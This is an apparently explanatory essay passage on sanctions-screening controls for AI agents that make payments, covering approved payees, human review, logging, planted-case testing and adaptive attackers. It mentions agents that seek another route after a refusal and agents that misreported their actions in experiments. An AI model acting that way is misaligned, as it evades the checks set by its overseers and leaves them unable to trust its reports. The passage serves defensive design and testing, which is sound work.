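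Suppose the shop combines these controls, and its agent finds the bearing for $3,900 at a foreign distributor the shop has never used. The agent may search anywhere, but the signing service pays only approved payees, so the agent can't keep choosing a blocked party as Bank of America's router did. The agent therefore submits the distributor for approval, with its legal name, registration number, address, directors, owners and bank details.

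The screening software runs the registry, ownership and bank-account checks described earlier, which can reveal that an unlisted company has blocked owners or that an account is in another company's name. It compares every name with that day's sanctions lists, to avoid repeating Apple's failure to screen the name of SIS's owner. It uses a language model only for the hard cases.

The agent then screens the distributor's bank and any intermediary bank in the payment instructions, or the wallet address if it is paying in stablecoin, because a lawful order can still be paid through a blocked party. The shop's own bank has to screen the rest of the route.

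The $3,900 then counts toward a weekly total for the distributor's real owner. That total covers payments to every company the owner is known to control, from every card, account and wallet the shop uses, so a manager who splits an order among several of those companies still faces a single limit. Dakota, a payments platform, also counts scheduled payments before they go out, so an agent can't promise more than its budget allows. When a customer adds a payee to an agent's mandate, Dakota requires an overall ceiling, because otherwise each new payee would bring a new budget.

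Suppose the only problem is that one director has the same name as a listed person, and the registry gives no birth date. The software holds the order for a person to review, since models that clear alerts without human review dismiss some true matches. The agent can ask the distributor for a document, but it can't release the payment. Enzer and colleagues warn that enforcement authorities may treat the lack of this escalation step as evidence of inadequate controls. The purchasing manager wants the bearing, so someone else should review the order.

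If the reviewer approves, the signing service signs exactly the order the reviewer saw. Any change to the payee, account or amount cancels the approval. This prevents the agent, or a faulty tool between the agent and the bank, from altering the details after the check, as bank employees did when they removed sanctioned clients' names.

If the reviewer refuses, the software records the refusal against the distributor's registration number, accounts, addresses and owners. It holds any new order that shares one of these details, even if the name or amount is different. The hold is meant to catch agents that look for another route after a refusal. The software also sends the agent a clear message that the decision is final and that it should buy elsewhere or report the task as unfinished.

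Privy recommends generic refusal messages, because detailed ones let someone discover what is on the list by trial and error. OFAC's list is public, so a generic message does little to protect it, but it does help hide a company's match thresholds and its own warning signs. A short message can make clear that the refusal is final without giving a reason.

After a technical failure, the agent should be able to resend the same order but not create a new one until the software has confirmed the outcome of the first. Coinbase warns that making a new payment while an earlier one is still pending can charge the buyer twice.

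The signing service should write the log, because agents in experiments often misreported what they had done. For each order, it should record the evidence, the version of the list, the match scores, the reviewer's reasons and any refused attempts. These records would make a lookback possible. US sanctions rules require companies to keep transaction records for ten years.

Screening continues after the bearing arrives, because an existing supplier can become blocked, as SIS did. Whenever OFAC changes its list, the software compares the new entries with approved payees, pending orders and past payments. If the distributor is now listed, the software suspends it and cancels any unsent payments, including refunds.

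The software also has to confirm that the list is complete, which Starling failed to do for years. If an update fails, Privy suggests using the last good list up to a maximum age that the deployer sets in advance. The shop could reasonably set that limit at one day and hold all orders once the list is older, since delivering a bearing late usually costs less than a sanctions case.

This design would not stop an agent's owner from deliberately paying a blocked party, because the owner controls the signing service. A front company with clean records and a convincing nominal owner could also pass every step. Nobody appears to have published a test of the whole design.

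### Will human review be swamped?

Agents can make payments far faster than people can review them. Coinbase's *CDP Facilitator* page reports more than 100 million transactions worth $28 million, or about 28 cents each. Suppose 0.1 percent of them needed review, at 12 minutes each, the average for human reviewers at TikTok Pay. Checking those payments, worth $28,000 in total, would take 20,000 hours, or about a year's work for ten full-time reviewers.

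This objection rules out reviewing individual payments, but an agent that pays the same website 10,000 times needs only one decision about who owns it. If the Ohio shop considers 20 new sellers a month and the checks flag 5 percent of honest ones, someone has to review about one case a month.

A platform that runs agents for 10,000 such shops would face 10,000 cases a month, or 2,000 hours of work, if every shop found different sellers. If the shops had only 20,000 new sellers among them, sharing decisions would cut that to 1,000 cases and 200 hours. But one wrong approval would then let every shop's agent pay the same blocked party. Bank of America's suppression rule had this weakness. To limit it, an approval should expire when the seller's owners, bank details or list status change.

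The platform can also limit how many unfamiliar sellers the agents may submit each day, so that its reviewers can keep up. It should refuse payment in any case that nobody reviews in time, because paying by default could let a blocked party through when reviewers fall behind.

Review will still be too expensive for some purchases. Nobody will spend 12 minutes reviewing an unknown seller for a 28-cent data purchase, but the deployer can't skip the check, because sanctions law has no minimum amount. The agent will usually buy from an approved seller instead. This puts honest new sellers at a disadvantage. Letting them submit documents before they have a customer would reduce it.

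### Testing with planted cases

A deployer can estimate how often the system fails by giving the agent test orders with known right answers. These should include listed names with small spelling changes, a company with two blocked owners at 25 percent each, a blocked bank on the payment route, an approved seller with a new account, a split order, and a refused seller that returns under another name. The deployer should also delete or freeze the list to see whether anyone notices. Privy points out that a rule that never triggers looks the same as a working one until someone tests it with a listed address.

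These tests should run through the whole system with simulated money. A miss occurs whenever the signing service signs a prohibited order, even if some part of the system raised an alert.

Suppose the system stops all 300 prohibited orders in a test. If its true miss rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. Setting that equal to 5 percent gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or 0.99 percent. A system with a higher miss rate would have less than a 5 percent chance of stopping all 300, so the tester can say with 95 percent confidence that the miss rate on such cases is below about 1 percent. After a test with no misses, dividing 3 by the number of cases gives a quick estimate of this upper limit.

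| Independent cases | Misses | Highest plausible miss rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% |

Different spellings of the same name may not be independent tests. If the tester writes ten spellings for each of 30 listed companies, the software may catch or miss all ten spellings of a name together. In the worst case, the test contains only 30 independent cases, and the bound rises to 9.5 percent. The bound for each type of problem also depends on how many cases of that type the test includes. If only 30 of the 300 orders involve hidden owners, catching all 30 still leaves a possible miss rate of 9.5 percent for hidden owners.

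The bound also depends on the mix of cases. Results from a test of mostly misspelled names are weak evidence of how a system will perform when it mostly screens front companies. If developers fix a miss, they need new cases for the next test, because they may have fitted the fix to the old ones. They should also repeat the test whenever they change the model, the instructions or the payment tools.

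The test should include honest sellers, since a system that refused every order would have no misses. If screening held 15 of 300 honest sellers, the deployer could estimate that about 5 percent of newcomers would face a delay and plan its reviewers' time.

### Why the bound fails against someone who adapts

The calculation assumes that real cases resemble a random sample of the test cases. But a blocked party who wants to be paid will look for cases that the system gets wrong. If 1 percent of possible disguises would get through, someone who tried 100 chosen independently at random would have a 63 percent chance of finding at least one that worked. They could then use it for every payment until the deployer noticed.

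An attacker who knows that the shop never looks beyond a seller's direct owners can add another company to the ownership chain and pass on the first attempt. The average miss rate over 300 planted cases would not predict that attacker's chance of passing.

A deployer can make this search harder by linking repeated attempts, giving generic refusals, and having a person review any seller that keeps returning with new details. But someone who uses a new company and a new account for every attempt may leave nothing to link.

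To find these weaknesses, the deployer needs testers who can also adapt. It could give them a budget to set up companies and websites, let them see each refusal, and pay them for every prohibited order they get signed. The deployer would learn which weaknesses to fix and get some idea of how much time and money an attack takes. It could not calculate a miss rate from the results, because the next attacker may try something that none of the testers thought of.
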